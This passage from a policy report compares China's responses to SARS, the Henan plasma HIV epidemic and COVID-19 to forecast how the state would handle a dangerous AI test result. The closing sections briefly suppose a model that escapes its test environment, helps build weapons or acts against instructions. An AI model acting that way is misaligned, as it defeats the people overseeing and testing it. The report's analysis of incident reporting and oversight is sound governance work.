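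Rumours of a "deadly flu" spread by text message on February 8, and people in Guangzhou emptied the pharmacies. The province held press conferences three days later, and the city announced that it had the illness "comprehensively" under control. On February 23, after some reporters questioned this claim, the provincial propaganda bureau stopped coverage of the illness. The media silence lasted through the March 2003 session of the National People's Congress, China's parliament, which made Hu Jintao president and Wen Jiabao premier. The Los Angeles Times' *Fearing Panic, China Remains Quiet About Mystery Illness* reported that the authorities had told the media not to cover the story during the two-week meeting.

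SARS had reached Beijing by March 2, when the army's 301 Hospital admitted the first known patient in northern China. The doctors in charge knew very little about the disease. Staff soon received a briefing on SARS and an order to keep quiet so as not to distract from the Congress, according to Feng (2023), in *Doctor who exposed the size of the 2003 SARS outbreak dies*.

On April 3 the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that Beijing had 12 cases and three deaths. Jiang Yanyong, who had been chief surgeon at the 301 Hospital, asked his colleagues and learned of at least 60 patients and seven deaths there alone, the South China Morning Post reported. He described this in a letter to the state broadcaster CCTV and to Phoenix, a Hong Kong channel friendly to Beijing. Both ignored it, according to LAist's *Jiang Yanyong, the doctor who exposed the size of the 2003 SARS*, and the letter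 then reached foreign journalists. The state watched Jiang until he died in 2023, and censors then suppressed the news of his death and his name.

It is unclear how much the top leaders knew. The health ministry had heard about the disease in January, and Huang assumes that the minister told the vice premier responsible for health, but there is no record of what they discussed. Beijing's city government hid the scale of the outbreak from the Party's leaders and turned down the ministry's help. The army ran 16 of the capital's 175 hospitals and withheld its figures until mid-April. The ministry had to negotiate with both the city and the army because its minister did not sit on the Politburo and could not give orders to either. When the State Council met on April 2, it relied on the ministry's briefing and declared SARS "under effective control".

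That meeting produced little reaction at lower levels, but the Standing Committee meeting on April 17 mobilized the whole system. Huang attributes the difference to the Party's ability to make its priorities unmistakable. Even so, the leaders seem to have improvised. Joseph Fewsmith, in *China's Response to SARS*, notes that on April 18 the official news agency named Zhang and the mayor, Meng Xuenong, as deputy heads of a new SARS task force. On the morning of April 20, officials were still telling foreign reporters that both men would speak at that day's press conference. Neither came, because the Party had dismissed them, and Beijing's official case count rose from 37 to 339.

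### The campaign

The response reached level 4 within a week. On April 23 the State Council set up a national headquarters under Vice Premier Wu Yi, with a fund of 2 billion yuan. Inspection teams went to 26 provinces to look for unreported cases, and by the end of May the authorities had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials. Beijing closed its schools on April 24 and had 18,000 people in quarantine by May 7. Builders put up a SARS hospital at Xiaotangshan, on the edge of the city, in about a week, and the army sent 1,200 medical staff to it. Fewsmith suspects that the new mayor, Wang Qishan, wanted the hospital partly as proof of his authority, though the city badly needed the beds.

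The government took decisive action 80 days after the secret report of January 27. Counting from the first known case gives 152 days, but that is too harsh, because nobody could have recognised a new disease from one patient in Foshan.

The campaign had the faults that the theories of campaign-style enforcement predict. Local officials found it safer to do too much than too little, so until June 2 Shanghai quarantined healthy travellers from Beijing for ten days. Residents of a town near Tianjin ransacked a building because they believed it would house SARS patients. Figures remained unreliable, because reported cases fell when superiors demanded fewer. But the epidemic did end, and the last two patients left hospital in Beijing on August 16, so "overreaction" describes some local measures better than the national policy. Quarantine also suited the disease, since people with SARS mostly infect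 others once they are visibly ill, but nobody knows whether the same methods would suit an AI emergency.

The openness ended before the outbreak did. On May 2 the state news agency reported that 70 sailors had died in a submarine accident, a kind of news it had always suppressed. But police investigated 107 cases of people spreading "rumours" about SARS by phone or online, and in June The Japan Times' *China a laggard in preemptive reforms* (2003) reported that a former propaganda official had taken over as editor of the newspaper Southern Weekend.

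### Why the leaders changed course

Most accounts attribute the reversal to foreign exposure. Huang writes that the *Time* article caused a political earthquake in Beijing, and the Standing Committee did meet eight days after it appeared. But Western newspapers had been writing about the cover-up since February 11 without much effect. Jiang may not have told Premier Wen anything new. According to Washington Post reporting cited by Fewsmith, Wen was already talking on April 7 about the army's failure to report its cases. Jiang's disclosure did allow anyone in the world to contradict the official count. However, the WHO's experts finally got into Beijing's military hospitals on April 9, the day the article appeared, so the real number would probably have come out soon anyway.

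The spread to the capital must have mattered, since Guangdong's hundreds of cases in February did not lead to any known Standing Committee meeting. But the meeting on April 17 came more than six weeks after Beijing's first patient. Being close to the outbreak did not help the leaders much while the city government and the army were hiding its size.

Willy Lam, a journalist who covered Chinese politics, gave an economic explanation in China Brief's *SARS Crisis*, published that April. He thought the authorities began to pay attention in late March more because foreign businesspeople were cancelling trips and events than because the number of patients was rising. A Guangdong official told him that Beijing was treating SARS mainly as a question of China's international prestige. The choice of Wu Yi, who was known abroad as a trade negotiator, fits this reading. Lam, in *SARS*, put the loss at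 perhaps half a percentage point of that year's growth, and Huang gives 0.7 points. But provincial officials had initially kept quiet partly to protect the economy, so worry about growth led to silence before foreigners knew about the outbreak and to candour afterwards.

Hu and Wen, who were new in office, may also have used the crisis to establish themselves. Jiang Zemin, Hu's predecessor, still led the armed forces, and Zhang had been his personal doctor. Time reported that Hu and Wen apparently decided on the dismissals without consulting Jiang. But the mayor was one of Hu's own allies, so the dismissals were not simply a purge of Jiang's allies. On April 14, three days before the decisive meeting, Hu said that Guangdong had the disease under effective control, which would be odd if he was planning to win authority through honesty. Fewsmith thinks that the unfinished transfer of power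 slowed the response. The new leadership probably explains the dismissals better than it explains the timing of the policy change.

All four pressures peaked within about three weeks, so we cannot separate their effects using this case alone. Most plausibly, the leaders were already worried, and then outsiders became able to check the figures. As with the city official in the worked example, concealment was no longer worthwhile once discovery was nearly certain.

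If this is right, Xi Jinping's greater power changes less than one might expect. Huang blames part of the delay on collective leadership, because more people of equal rank had to agree. Xi would not face that problem, but he would still depend on subordinates for the numbers, and they have more reason to fear him than officials had to fear Hu.

### A system for counting the sick

The government's main remedy was technical. For decades, counties had mailed in monthly totals of infectious disease cases, which took 30 to 40 days to pass through the city and the province to the ministry, according to *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014*. Computers came into use in the 1980s, but the figures still passed through every level, and officials at each one could delay or change them.

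The internet-based system that replaced this in 2004 lets hospitals enter each patient directly. *Surveillance systems for neglected tropical diseases* emphasises the change from reporting totals to reporting individual cases, which are harder to manipulate. Hospitals must report SARS and the most dangerous class of diseases within two hours of diagnosis, and most others within 24 hours, according to *Epidemiological features and trends in the mortality rates*. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* puts the system's cost at 730 million yuan, of which local governments paid about two thirds. By the end of 2006, the network included every disease control centre, 95% of medical institutions at county level and above, and 70% of rural health centres, according to *Early Warning of Infectious Diseases in Hospitals*.

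The government also addressed gaps in the law. Regulations issued on May 12, 2003 required the State Council to set up a joint headquarters in any health emergency that included military departments. Parliament revised the infectious disease law in 2004 and passed a general Emergency Response Law in 2007.

Like the automatic pollution monitors, the reporting system was meant to stop local governments from withholding bad news. It had a weakness the monitors lacked, because a person had to decide whether to report a patient. That decision is easy with measles, but a doctor who sees an unfamiliar pneumonia may want to ask the hospital's managers first, and the managers may want to ask the city. The system failed in roughly this way in Wuhan in 2019. Tony Saich, a China specialist at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that Xi's leadership had not learned from SARS.

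If the CAC ran a similar system for dangerous AI test results, someone would first have to list the reportable events, and the most worrying behaviour might well be missing from that list.

### Henan: a halt without an admission

SARS is well known partly because the government eventually acted on it. Judging the Chinese state only by cases like this would make it look more responsive than it is, so it also helps to look at an epidemic that officials managed to keep quiet.

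In the early 1990s, commercial stations in Henan, a poor and crowded province, paid farmers for their blood plasma. Local health authorities or hospitals ran many of these stations. Staff pooled several sellers' blood, removed the plasma and returned the red cells to them, so one infected seller could infect the others. Wang Shuping, a doctor at a station in the district of Zhoukou, found hepatitis C in 34% of 64 samples and told the health ministry in July 1992. According to her account, *How I Discovered the HIV Epidemic and What Happened to Me Afterwards* (2012), the ministry ordered screening for hepatitis C seven months later, and the station's managers threw her out.

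In March 1995 she examined a seller with HIV, and provincial officials told her that testing every station would cost too much. She bought test kits with her own savings, sampled 409 sellers and found that 13% had the virus. In Beijing she happened to meet Zeng Yi, president of the national academy of preventive medicine. His laboratory tested 16 of her samples and found 13 positive and three suspicious, and he said they must tell the ministry at once. In March 1996, on orders from the central leadership, police in Henan arrested the heads of stations that were operating. In April the authorities closed all stations in the country until they could test for HIV.

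That is level 4 on the scale used for AI, a nationwide halt, and it came about a year after the first sign of HIV in Zhoukou. Other sources suggest a faster reaction. *Evolution of China's response to HIV/AIDS* (Wu, Sullivan and colleagues, 2007) dates the closures from 1995 and calls them quick. Neighbouring Hebei did react quickly. A hospital there found an infected seller in February 1995, and the province shut all its plasma centres that year, according to *Eighteen-year follow-up report of the surveillance and prevention of an HIV/AIDS outbreak*. Even this was too late for most of the victims. *HIV-Infected Former Plasma Donors in Rural Central China* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2010) estimates that infections peaked in 1994. Some stations also kept operating illegally after the ban.

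The authorities did not tell the people they had failed to protect. Cowhig (2019, *Reporting on the Spread of HIV in China*), who worked at the US embassy at the time, saw an investigation report from the ministry's files that officials had stamped top secret. At a provincial conference in July 1996, the governor complained that someone had gone directly to the central government. Local officials later cut off the water and power to Wang Shuping's laboratory and stopped her pay. From Beijing she wrote three letters to the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, who later lost his job over SARS. His ministry forwarded the letters to the Henan authorities she was complaining about.

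Mass screening of the former sellers came only in 2004, nine years after her tests. Dou and colleagues found that untreated AIDS patients were almost five times as likely to die as treated ones. The national databases list about 37,000 infected sellers but omit most of those who died before the screening. *HCV 6a Prevalence in Guangdong Province Had the Origin from Vietnam* puts the number at 300,000, and some doctors and campaigners told Human Rights Watch that Henan alone had at least a million people with HIV.

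Embarrassment abroad seems to have helped here as well. In 2000 Cowhig told a table of diplomats and a visiting UN official about the secret documents. Wang Shuping later told him that three ministries had met within days and agreed to triple central spending on HIV prevention. Cowhig's account is second-hand and concerns his own influence. The government openly changed its policy after SARS. It began to offer free treatment, and on December 1, 2003 Wen shook hands with AIDS patients on television. *Turning Points in China's AIDS Response* (2010) attributes the shift to a combination of Chinese campaigners, foreign pressure, the changing epidemic and the aftermath of SARS.

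SARS and HIV differed in ways that matter for a forecast. SARS killed within weeks, and it infected doctors, people in Beijing and foreigners. HIV took a median of almost 12 years to develop into AIDS among the plasma sellers, and nearly all of them were farmers.

### What would carry over to AI

A foreign laboratory's AI test result would start from about the same position as the WHO's alert of March 15, 2003. Censors kept that alert out of the Chinese media, and the State Council did not meet on SARS for another 18 days. But the WHO could then damage China's trade by issuing travel advice, and its experts could ask to see the hospitals. A foreign laboratory has neither advantage. Foreign governments could apply pressure by refusing to use Chinese models, but Party conservatives were already saying in 2003 that "anti-China forces" were exploiting SARS, and that charge would be much easier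 to make about AI.

If a Chinese laboratory produced the result, the news might reach a ministry quickly and still change little for months, as in January 2003. A respected scientist in Beijing could do a great deal by repeating the test and vouching for it, as Zeng Yi did. The leaders might also believe the result, stop the dangerous work and classify the reason, a possibility that the Henan case raises and that people outside China tend to overlook. Foreign laboratories building similar systems would then learn nothing from the result.

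SARS is least useful as a precedent for an AI disaster abroad, because the SARS outbreaks in other countries had started in China. It would be a close precedent if a Chinese open-weight model caused the disaster. Foreigners would then hold evidence that Chinese officials could not classify, and the pressure would come through trade and travel, as it did in 2003.

An AI disaster in China would probably lead to weeks of denial or confusion, then level 4 measures within days of a Standing Committee meeting. The delay should be shortest if the harm is sudden, hits Beijing or another large city, and is visible to foreigners. If the victims are poor and the damage builds slowly, officials might hide it for years, as they did in Henan.

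## COVID-19, 2019 to 2022: late alarm, extreme control and sudden exit

China entered the winter of 2019 well prepared for another SARS. In July, more than 8,200 officials had taken part in an online drill about a traveller who arrives with an unknown fever. Hubei province had rehearsed for MERS, a related coronavirus disease, before its capital, Wuhan, hosted the World Military Games. In spring 2019, Gao Fu, director of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), had said he was "very confident" that SARS-like events would not recur (Yang 2026, *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*). Yet Gao learned from social media about the new coronavirus spreading through Wuhan.

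Xi Jinping was in charge from the first alarm until the controls ended almost three years later. That makes COVID-19 a better guide than SARS to how his government responds to a danger it does not yet understand.

### Twenty-seven days

Most of the dates below come from *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (Oxford University Press, 2024), which is adapted from *Wuhan*, the political scientist Dali Yang's book reconstructing the outbreak.

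| Date | Inside the system | In public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 27, 2019 | A laboratory in Guangzhou identifies a new coronavirus; several Wuhan hospitals report unexplained pneumonia to local disease control centres | Nothing |
| December 30 | Wuhan's health commission asks hospitals for cases and demands secrecy | Its notices leak; doctors' warnings circulate online |
| December 31 | Experts from Beijing arrive | Wuhan announces 27 cases but no coronavirus |
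| January 3, 2020 | The National Health Commission restricts samples and publication | State television has just reported the punishment of eight "rumourmongers" |
| January 5 | A Shanghai laboratory sequences the whole virus and warns the commission | 59 cases, "no clear evidence" of spread between people |
| January 7 | Xi sets "requirements" for handling the outbreak | Nothing about them until February |
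| January 14 and 15 | The head of the commission warns the provinces; China CDC declares its highest internal emergency level | The risk of sustained spread is "low" |
| January 20 | Xi orders officials to take the outbreak seriously | Zhong Nanshan says the virus spreads between people |
| January 22 and 23 | Xi approves closing the exits from Hubei | Wuhan announces at about 2:30 a.m. that it will close at 10 a.m. |

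A private company produced the first laboratory result and shared it. On December 24 doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital sent lung fluid from a 65-year-old deliveryman to Vision Medicals in Guangzhou. Three days later the company had sequenced most of the virus and seen that it closely resembled SARS, according to Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020). It telephoned the hospital instead of sending a written report, and its executives then seem to have travelled to Wuhan to talk to the hospital and disease control officials. The genomics company BGI also found the virus in samples from Wuhan, and the city's health commission had its results by January 1.

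Li Wenliang's warning, the most famous, was partly wrong. Another company had tested a 41-year-old patient with no link to the Huanan seafood market, where many of the early patients worked or shopped, and had mistakenly reported SARS. The virus was new, though about 80% similar to the SARS virus. On the evening of December 30, Li, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, and several other doctors sent the result privately to friends and colleagues so that they could protect themselves, and the messages spread across the internet. The police punished people for saying "SARS", and on January 3 Li signed a police letter acknowledging that what he had done was "illegal". He later caught the virus from a patient and died on February 7, aged 34.

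"Doctors in Wuhan were afraid," Yang told the Associated Press (*China didn't warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days*, 2020). The leaders of Li's hospital tried to stop staff from wearing masks.

The orders about samples are harder to judge. On January 1 an official from Hubei's health commission telephoned a genomics company and told it to stop testing samples from Wuhan and destroy those it had, an employee told Caixin. Two days later the National Health Commission forbade laboratories to publish anything about the disease. It also told them to hand their samples to designated institutions or destroy them, but did not name any such institutions. *Beijing ordered destruction of early coronavirus samples, secret memo shows*, by the American advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, reproduces the order. A Chinese health official, Liu Dengfeng, confirmed the order that May but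 said it had prevented biosafety risks, according to Al Arabiya's *China admits that labs destroyed coronavirus samples on safety concerns* (2020).

Liu's reason makes some sense, since a laboratory without proper containment should not store a virus like SARS, but it does not explain the ban on publishing. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai published the genome on January 11, before the government did, and the city's health commission then ordered the team's laboratory to close. The South China Morning Post could not establish whether the closure was related to the publication.

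### Who knew what in January

Xi's instructions of January 7 are known about only because he mentioned them in a speech to the Politburo Standing Committee on February 3. In the speech, *Remarks on Novel Coronavirus Response* (Xi, 2020), which the Party journal Qiushi published, he said he had set requirements for controlling the disease at the committee's meeting on January 7. Nobody outside has seen those requirements. The Japan Times (2020) described the publication as an apparent attempt to quell public anger by showing that Xi had led the response from the start.

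Xi may have taken the outbreak seriously on January 7, in which case the 13 days of public reassurance that followed happened while he was in charge and perhaps with his agreement. Or he may have made a routine remark that his staff later presented as leadership. The second reading seems somewhat more likely, because he made a state visit to Myanmar in mid-January. Either way, the leaders heard of the outbreak much sooner than they had heard of SARS.

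A case abroad prompted the government to act. On January 13 Thailand confirmed that a traveller from Wuhan had the virus. The next day Ma Xiaowei, head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials to pass on instructions from Xi, Premier Li Keqiang and Vice Premier Sun Chunlan. According to a memo that the Associated Press obtained, Ma called the outbreak "the most severe challenge since SARS in 2003", said that spread between people was possible and told every locality to prepare for a pandemic. The commission then sent the provinces 63 pages of instructions, marked not for public disclosure. Officials distributed test kits and relaxed the criteria for confirming cases, and Wuhan's count of new cases rose from four to 17 and then to 136.

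The public learned none of this for six days. On January 15 the head of China CDC's emergency centre told state television that the risk of sustained spread between people was low. That same day, his agency put him in charge of planning for a top-level emergency. Wuhan held a banquet for tens of thousands, and by January 20 more than 3,000 people had caught the virus.

Specialists disagree about how much harm the six-day delay did. The epidemiologist Zuo-Feng Zhang thought that acting six days earlier might have kept Wuhan's hospitals from collapse. But Ray Yip, former head of the US CDC's China office, considered the delay "not an unreasonable" one, and Benjamin Cowling of the University of Hong Kong pointed out that officials who raise a false alarm find it harder to mobilise people the next time. Beijing also did more than it admitted. *China's Mid-January 2020 'Patriotic Health Campaign'*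 describes a national hygiene campaign that a central commission launched on January 14. The campaign was officially against seasonal infections, but a deputy head of the National Health Commission publicly linked it to the epidemic.

Zhong Nanshan, a lung specialist famous for his work on SARS, ended the silence. He distrusted the optimism of Wuhan's officials, partly because of what former students working there told him. On January 19 he and other experts finished assessing the city and took their alarm to senior officials in Beijing. The following evening he said on state television that the virus was spreading between people and had infected 14 medical staff. The government had already been preparing for a pandemic for almost a week, but Zhong probably settled the argument about whether to tell the public, and people trusted him.

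Xi then approved the closure of Hubei on the afternoon of January 22. The city government gave Wuhan's 11 million people seven and a half hours' notice, and about 500,000 of them left in that time. By the end of the month every province had declared its highest level of health emergency, which is level 4 on this report's scale for AI. The lockdown began 27 days after the first laboratory result, whereas with SARS, 80 days passed between the expert report in Guangdong and the Standing Committee's order to stop hiding cases.

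### Why the reporting system did not work

China's early warning system for disease outbreaks was running, and doctors could use it to report a patient with "pneumonia of unknown etiology", meaning unknown cause. Officials had been training hospitals to do so for years. In early December 2019, a deputy director of Hubei's disease control centre had called for the province to be "number one nationwide" in the quality of its reports. Yet the South China Morning Post's *Why did China's multimillion-dollar early warning system fail?* quotes Yang Gonghuan, a former deputy director of China CDC who helped set up the system, as saying that nobody used it for the whole of December.

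Hospitals answered to local Party and health officials as well as to the reporting rules, and over the years they came to let those officials decide whether to report awkward infections, according to a New York Times investigation republished by the NZ Herald. This did little harm while the infections were minor. In Wuhan, a district official told a hospital doctor on January 3 to report cases "only after superiors had notified us". When another hospital entered two patients in the reporting system on January 9, the system confirmed receipt, but the entries then disappeared.

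Each disease control centre answers to its own city's health commission rather than to China CDC, so direct reporting still depended on people whose careers local officials controlled. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, later said that a local official could disclose information only with authorisation from above. The city and the province were also holding their annual political meetings that January, and the media are supposed to carry good news during them.

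It is still unclear which officials failed to pass on information about the outbreak. Hubei's officials maintain that they passed the information to Beijing promptly at the end of December, and they gave the doctor Zhang Jixian an award for reporting seven cases on December 29. Good Authority contrasts this with a remark by a deputy head of China CDC that direct reporting was "not activated that expeditiously". For almost two weeks from January 5, China CDC's internal bulletins registered no new cases, and the Associated Press could not tell whether local officials had failed to report them or national officials had failed to record them. Echowall notes that the government's account of the epidemic, published in June 2020, does not mention the system for unexplained pneumonia.

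Besides the concealment, experts misjudged the evidence they had. SARS had come from animals in markets, and most of the first patients in Wuhan had some connection with the Huanan market. On December 30 investigators therefore defined a case as a pneumonia patient who had been exposed to the market, or a member of such a patient's family. This definition made it nearly impossible to refute the theory that the market was the source, because patients who had caught the virus from strangers did not count as cases. When the market closed on January 1, new cases seemed to stop.

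There was contrary evidence from the beginning. The first three of Zhang Jixian's seven patients were a family with no known link to the market. In Shenzhen, the microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung confirmed on January 12 that six members of one family had the virus. He said he informed disease control centres at every level, but Shenzhen recorded no case until January 19. Yang explained in an interview with Peaple (2024, *Dali Yang*) that some leading experts had wanted a narrow definition because a wider one would have meant testing huge numbers of people in the flu season.

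Two expert teams from Beijing accepted the local account of the outbreak. The leader of one said on January 6 that there was "absolutely no chance" of the virus spreading widely through holiday travel. The leader of the other called the outbreak "preventable and controllable" and then caught the virus. On January 12 the World Health Organization said in *COVID-19* (2020) that it was reassured by the quality of the investigation and repeated that no health workers had caught the disease, although more than half a dozen doctors and nurses had already fallen ill.

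Ran, reviewing Yang's book *Wuhan*, writes that it attributes the late alarm to a combination of political structure, bureaucratic process and cognitive bias. An official who wanted to hide cases and an honest expert who believed in the market theory would both have chosen the same case definition, and each made the other's mistake harder to notice. Better protection for whistleblowers would have helped to expose concealment, but it would not have corrected the experts' mistaken belief.

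### A threat becomes a test of loyalty

By February 3 Xi was calling the response to the virus an "all-out people's war". In a speech that day he told officials to obey the centre's "unified command" and threatened to punish anyone who thought only of their own area, worked superficially or shirked. He also said that "all the CPC Central Committee's judgments about the epidemic situation have been accurate". After that, criticism of the early response could only be directed at local officials. The Party soon replaced its secretaries in Hubei and Wuhan.

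The state sent 344 medical teams with more than 44,000 health workers to Hubei and turned Wuhan's convention centre into a 1,600-bed hospital. Huang, whose analysis of SARS described a similar reversal, calls the government's measures "draconian, even Orwellian" but says they seem to have brought down infections fairly quickly. Wuhan reopened in April.

After Li Wenliang's death caused an outburst of public anger, the government corrected the injustice to him and claimed him as its own, but it did not concede that doctors may warn the public. In March 2020 the National Supervisory Commission, the state's anti-corruption agency, found the police letter improper and advised the authorities to revoke it, as China Daily reported. On the same day, according to China Media Project (2020), the official news agency said that "hostile forces" had falsely presented Li as an opponent of the system and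 that he was really a loyal Party member.

For the next two years, the zero-COVID policy worked, at least as measured by deaths. It meant mass testing, contact tracing, quarantine for everyone exposed, and local lockdowns wherever a few cases appeared. *Inferring China’s excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* uses internet searches for funeral terms to estimate that about 1.48 million fewer people died between January 2020 and November 2022 than expected. China's leaders had good reason to be proud, and they cited the comparison with the West as evidence that their political system was superior.

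This success made the policy hard to question when the virus changed. The Omicron variant spread so easily that the old methods needed far more testing and far larger lockdowns to achieve the same result. Taipei Times (2022) reported that in March 2022 Xi spoke for the first time of getting the most control "at the least cost", and that officials and government-affiliated experts were discussing a slow easing. But Shanghai locked down some 25 million people for about two months that spring, and many of them ran short of food. In May the Standing Committee promised to fight all words and deeds that distorted, doubted or denied the policy. When the head of the WHO said a few days later that zero-COVID was unsustainable, censors removed his remarks from Chinese social media.

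Advice to change course counted for little partly because the case for caution was strong. Chinese vaccines protected less well against Omicron, many of the oldest people had not had them, and the government had authorised foreign mRNA vaccines only for expatriates. In May 2022 a model by Cai and colleagues projected 1.55 million deaths within six months if the country opened up without safeguards. The same study set out how to open safely, so an adviser could have used it to argue for a prepared exit as easily as for no exit at all.

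However, nobody could openly prepare for the end of a policy that the leadership had forbidden people to doubt. As during SARS, local officials found it safer to do too much than too little, and this time Xi himself commanded the campaign. The Party congress that would give him a third term was also due in October. According to a summary in Duke University's *APSI Visiting Scholars’ Seminar* (2026), Xi Chen finds that the strict controls around 2022 drove many people to try to emigrate and others to new forms of protest.

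### The exit

On December 7, 2022, the government lifted almost all controls. The writer Murong Xuecun, who had interviewed people in Wuhan during the first lockdown, called the move "a rash, one-man decision" in Taipei Times (2023) and said nobody knew what had changed Xi's mind. No record of the deliberations has come out, so all explanations rest on timing and plausibility.

Omicron is the best explanation for the sudden exit. It was already spreading across the country in November 2022, despite lockdowns and mass testing in many places, and by then the government was reconsidering the policy. A zero-case policy has no fallback once cases appear everywhere at once. If the authorities had largely lost control of the virus before December 7, that day's announcement ended a policy that had already failed.

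Local governments were also running short of money. They paid for much of the testing and quarantine, and Stanford APARC describes containment costs soaring as early as the summer of 2020, when these governments relied on land sales and off-the-books borrowing. This fiscal strain had been building for more than two years, which explains why local officials wanted relief but not why it came in that particular week.

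The protests fit the timing of the exit much better. On November 24 a fire in an apartment building in Ürümqi killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had delayed the rescue, which officials denied. Crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities demanded an end to the controls, and some demanded an end to Xi's rule. The policy collapsed within two weeks. Qian (2022) wrote that month that optimists could say the government had responded to the people, but she also expected it to tighten its control over public life.

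Omicron seems to have made the end of zero-COVID unavoidable, while the protests may explain the haste. The police dispersed the protests fairly easily, and without Omicron the government could probably have kept its policy with some concessions. Omicron would have ended zero-COVID even without the protests, but perhaps in the spring, after a winter spent vaccinating the old. The haste mattered because the wave arrived in midwinter and William Hurst of the University of Cambridge saw a "lack of attention to basic measures with vaccines". According to the abstract of a talk by Lynette Ong, published by UC Irvine (2025), many Chinese people then began to doubt that the Party could protect their lives.

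### Counting the dead

About nine in ten people in mainland China caught the virus between mid-December and mid-January, according to China CDC's surveillance. The agency confirmed only about 81,000 deaths in hospitals up to January 30, 2023. Fung, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID*, reviewed the studies that estimated excess deaths instead, meaning deaths from all causes beyond the number expected in normal times. Four of these studies cover the country or its cities:

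| Method | Period | Excess deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web searches for funeral terms | December to February | 713,000 |
| Obituaries from academic institutions, urban population only | December and January | 917,000 (range 425,000 to 1.45 million) |
| National survey asking about deaths in the family | December and January | 1.35 million |
| University obituaries combined with web searches, people aged 30 and over | December and January | 1.87 million (range 714,000 to 4.43 million) |

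Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) give the highest figure, in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*. They counted obituaries at two universities in Beijing and one in Harbin, where 12 people died in December instead of the expected three. Deaths at the Beijing universities that month were 403% above normal. They found that searches for words such as "crematorium" had risen and fallen closely with these deaths, and assumed that the same proportion held in every province. A province's excess deaths are (*R* − 1) times its expected deaths, where *R* is the ratio of actual to expected deaths. For Beijing as a whole, *R* was 3.30 and expected deaths were 16,399, which gives roughly 37,700 excess deaths.

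The method's main weakness is its small sample. The Harbin university recorded only 31 deaths in two months. Retired professors are also older than most people, but richer. Frightened people may also search for "crematorium" without having lost anyone.

Fung and colleagues attribute the low figure at the top of the table partly to a high estimate of normal deaths, 2.2 million against about 1.3 million in the other studies. Much of that gap arises because the study with the low figure covers three months instead of two. The monthly estimates of normal deaths are fairly close, and the studies disagree mainly about how many people actually died.

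Official death records would settle the matter, but only two studies had any, both from parts of Shanghai. In one district the authorities registered 20,990 deaths in about 11 weeks, when 7,651 would have been normal. This 174% increase is higher than any of the national estimates, though nobody knows how typical the district was. The official count was almost certainly too low by a factor of about nine or more.

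Whether the whole policy saved lives depends on which estimate is right. The search-volume study subtracts its 713,000 deaths from the 1.48 million avoided earlier, for a net saving of 767,000. Using Xiao and colleagues' central figure instead would give a net loss, although combining two methods in this way is crude. Forecasts from before the exit show that the leaders could have known the approximate death toll in advance. Most predicted between about one and two million deaths.

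### Learning after the fact

The leadership promised reform at once, but the most important part, a revised infectious disease law, took five years. The National Health Commission published a draft in October 2020 that dealt with many of the failures in Wuhan. The State Council approved a draft only in July 2023, after zero-COVID had ended, and parliament's standing committee passed the law in April 2025. Yang thinks the leaders learned slowly because the legitimacy of zero-COVID depended on celebrating success, and thorough reform would have required them to discuss the mistakes. Laws on less sensitive subjects, such as the wildlife trade and biosecurity, passed in 2020.

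The new rules are an improvement. Officials may now impose the strictest controls on an outbreak of unknown cause without waiting to identify the cause, and the law protects people who report in good faith. Hospitals must report abnormal signals as well as confirmed cases, and the authorities monitor online drug sales and public hotlines. Since February 2026, the first person to report a major outbreak can receive a reward. Yang concludes that China would probably handle the middle and later stages of the next outbreak better, but that bad news might still be risky to pass on in the first uncertain days.

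### From a virus to a dangerous model

COVID-19 supports the forecast of concealment followed by overreaction, except that honest experts contributed to the delay and the harsh response worked well for two years before it became excessive.

The commercial laboratories of December 2019 resemble a Chinese AI company that tests its own model and finds something alarming. The laboratories told the people they were supposed to tell, and within days an official ordered one of them to stop testing. A regulator could do the same to an AI company and, like the health commission with samples, have a respectable reason. A detailed report on how a model helps to build a weapon, or how it escaped its test environment, is dangerous to circulate. Secrecy would protect both the public and the officials, and outsiders could not tell which was the main purpose.

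Regulators could also repeat the mistake of the market theory with AI by defining incidents too narrowly. For example, they might count a loss of control only when a model acts against instructions in a public service, because the CAC already regulates public services. The official record would then omit incidents inside companies, where the problem is most likely to begin. One remedy would be for a list of reportable AI incidents to copy the disease law's new provision for an "unknown cause".

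Thailand's case suggests that foreign evidence can prompt Beijing to act when domestic evidence has not. Beijing acted within a day of Thailand confirming one patient, after weeks of evidence from Wuhan had failed to prompt action. The patient had come from Wuhan with the same virus, so nobody could dismiss the case as a product of foreign rivalry. A foreign laboratory's finding about a Chinese open-weight model would have some of the same influence.

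Observers abroad would probably also misread the government's first response to an AI warning. Between January 14 and 20, 2020, China's government had begun preparing for a pandemic, but anyone following its public statements would have concluded that it was doing nothing. After an AI warning, it might likewise send confidential orders to laboratories, and perhaps inspect them, weeks before announcing anything.

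The closure of Hubei, a province of about 60 million people, supports the expectation that a campaign could halt AI training within days. Advance notice would be a problem, though. Half a million people left Wuhan between the announcement and the closure, and news that a company must withdraw an open-weight model would prompt a similar rush to download it.

Ending a halt to AI development might be more dangerous than imposing it. If Xi declared that the halt had saved the country, officials would enforce the ban on harmless systems too, and researchers would hesitate to say which work could safely resume. Meanwhile, the pressure to catch up with foreign rivals would grow. If the government then suddenly lifted the ban, developers could all resume training at once, without the tests and safeguards the halt was meant to allow time for, much as China reopened without vaccinating enough of its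 old people.

Two differences between COVID-19 and AI limit the comparison. Infections can be counted, and once officials widened the case definition, the numbers rose every day and ended the argument about whether the danger was real. A dangerous AI model may produce only a handful of test results that experts interpret differently until something goes badly wrong. The ambiguity could also last for years, compared with about three weeks in Wuhan.

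The motives of China's leaders would also differ. A virus offers nobody an economic or military advantage, so they gave up growth by closing Wuhan but did not give a rival a weapon. Halting AI might give a rival one, or the leaders might believe it would. COVID-19 is therefore good evidence about how information moves and how much force the state can apply, but poor evidence about whether the leaders would use that force on a technology they want. Nothing in the history of the pandemic parallels the forecast that they would respond to danger by accelerating AI development.

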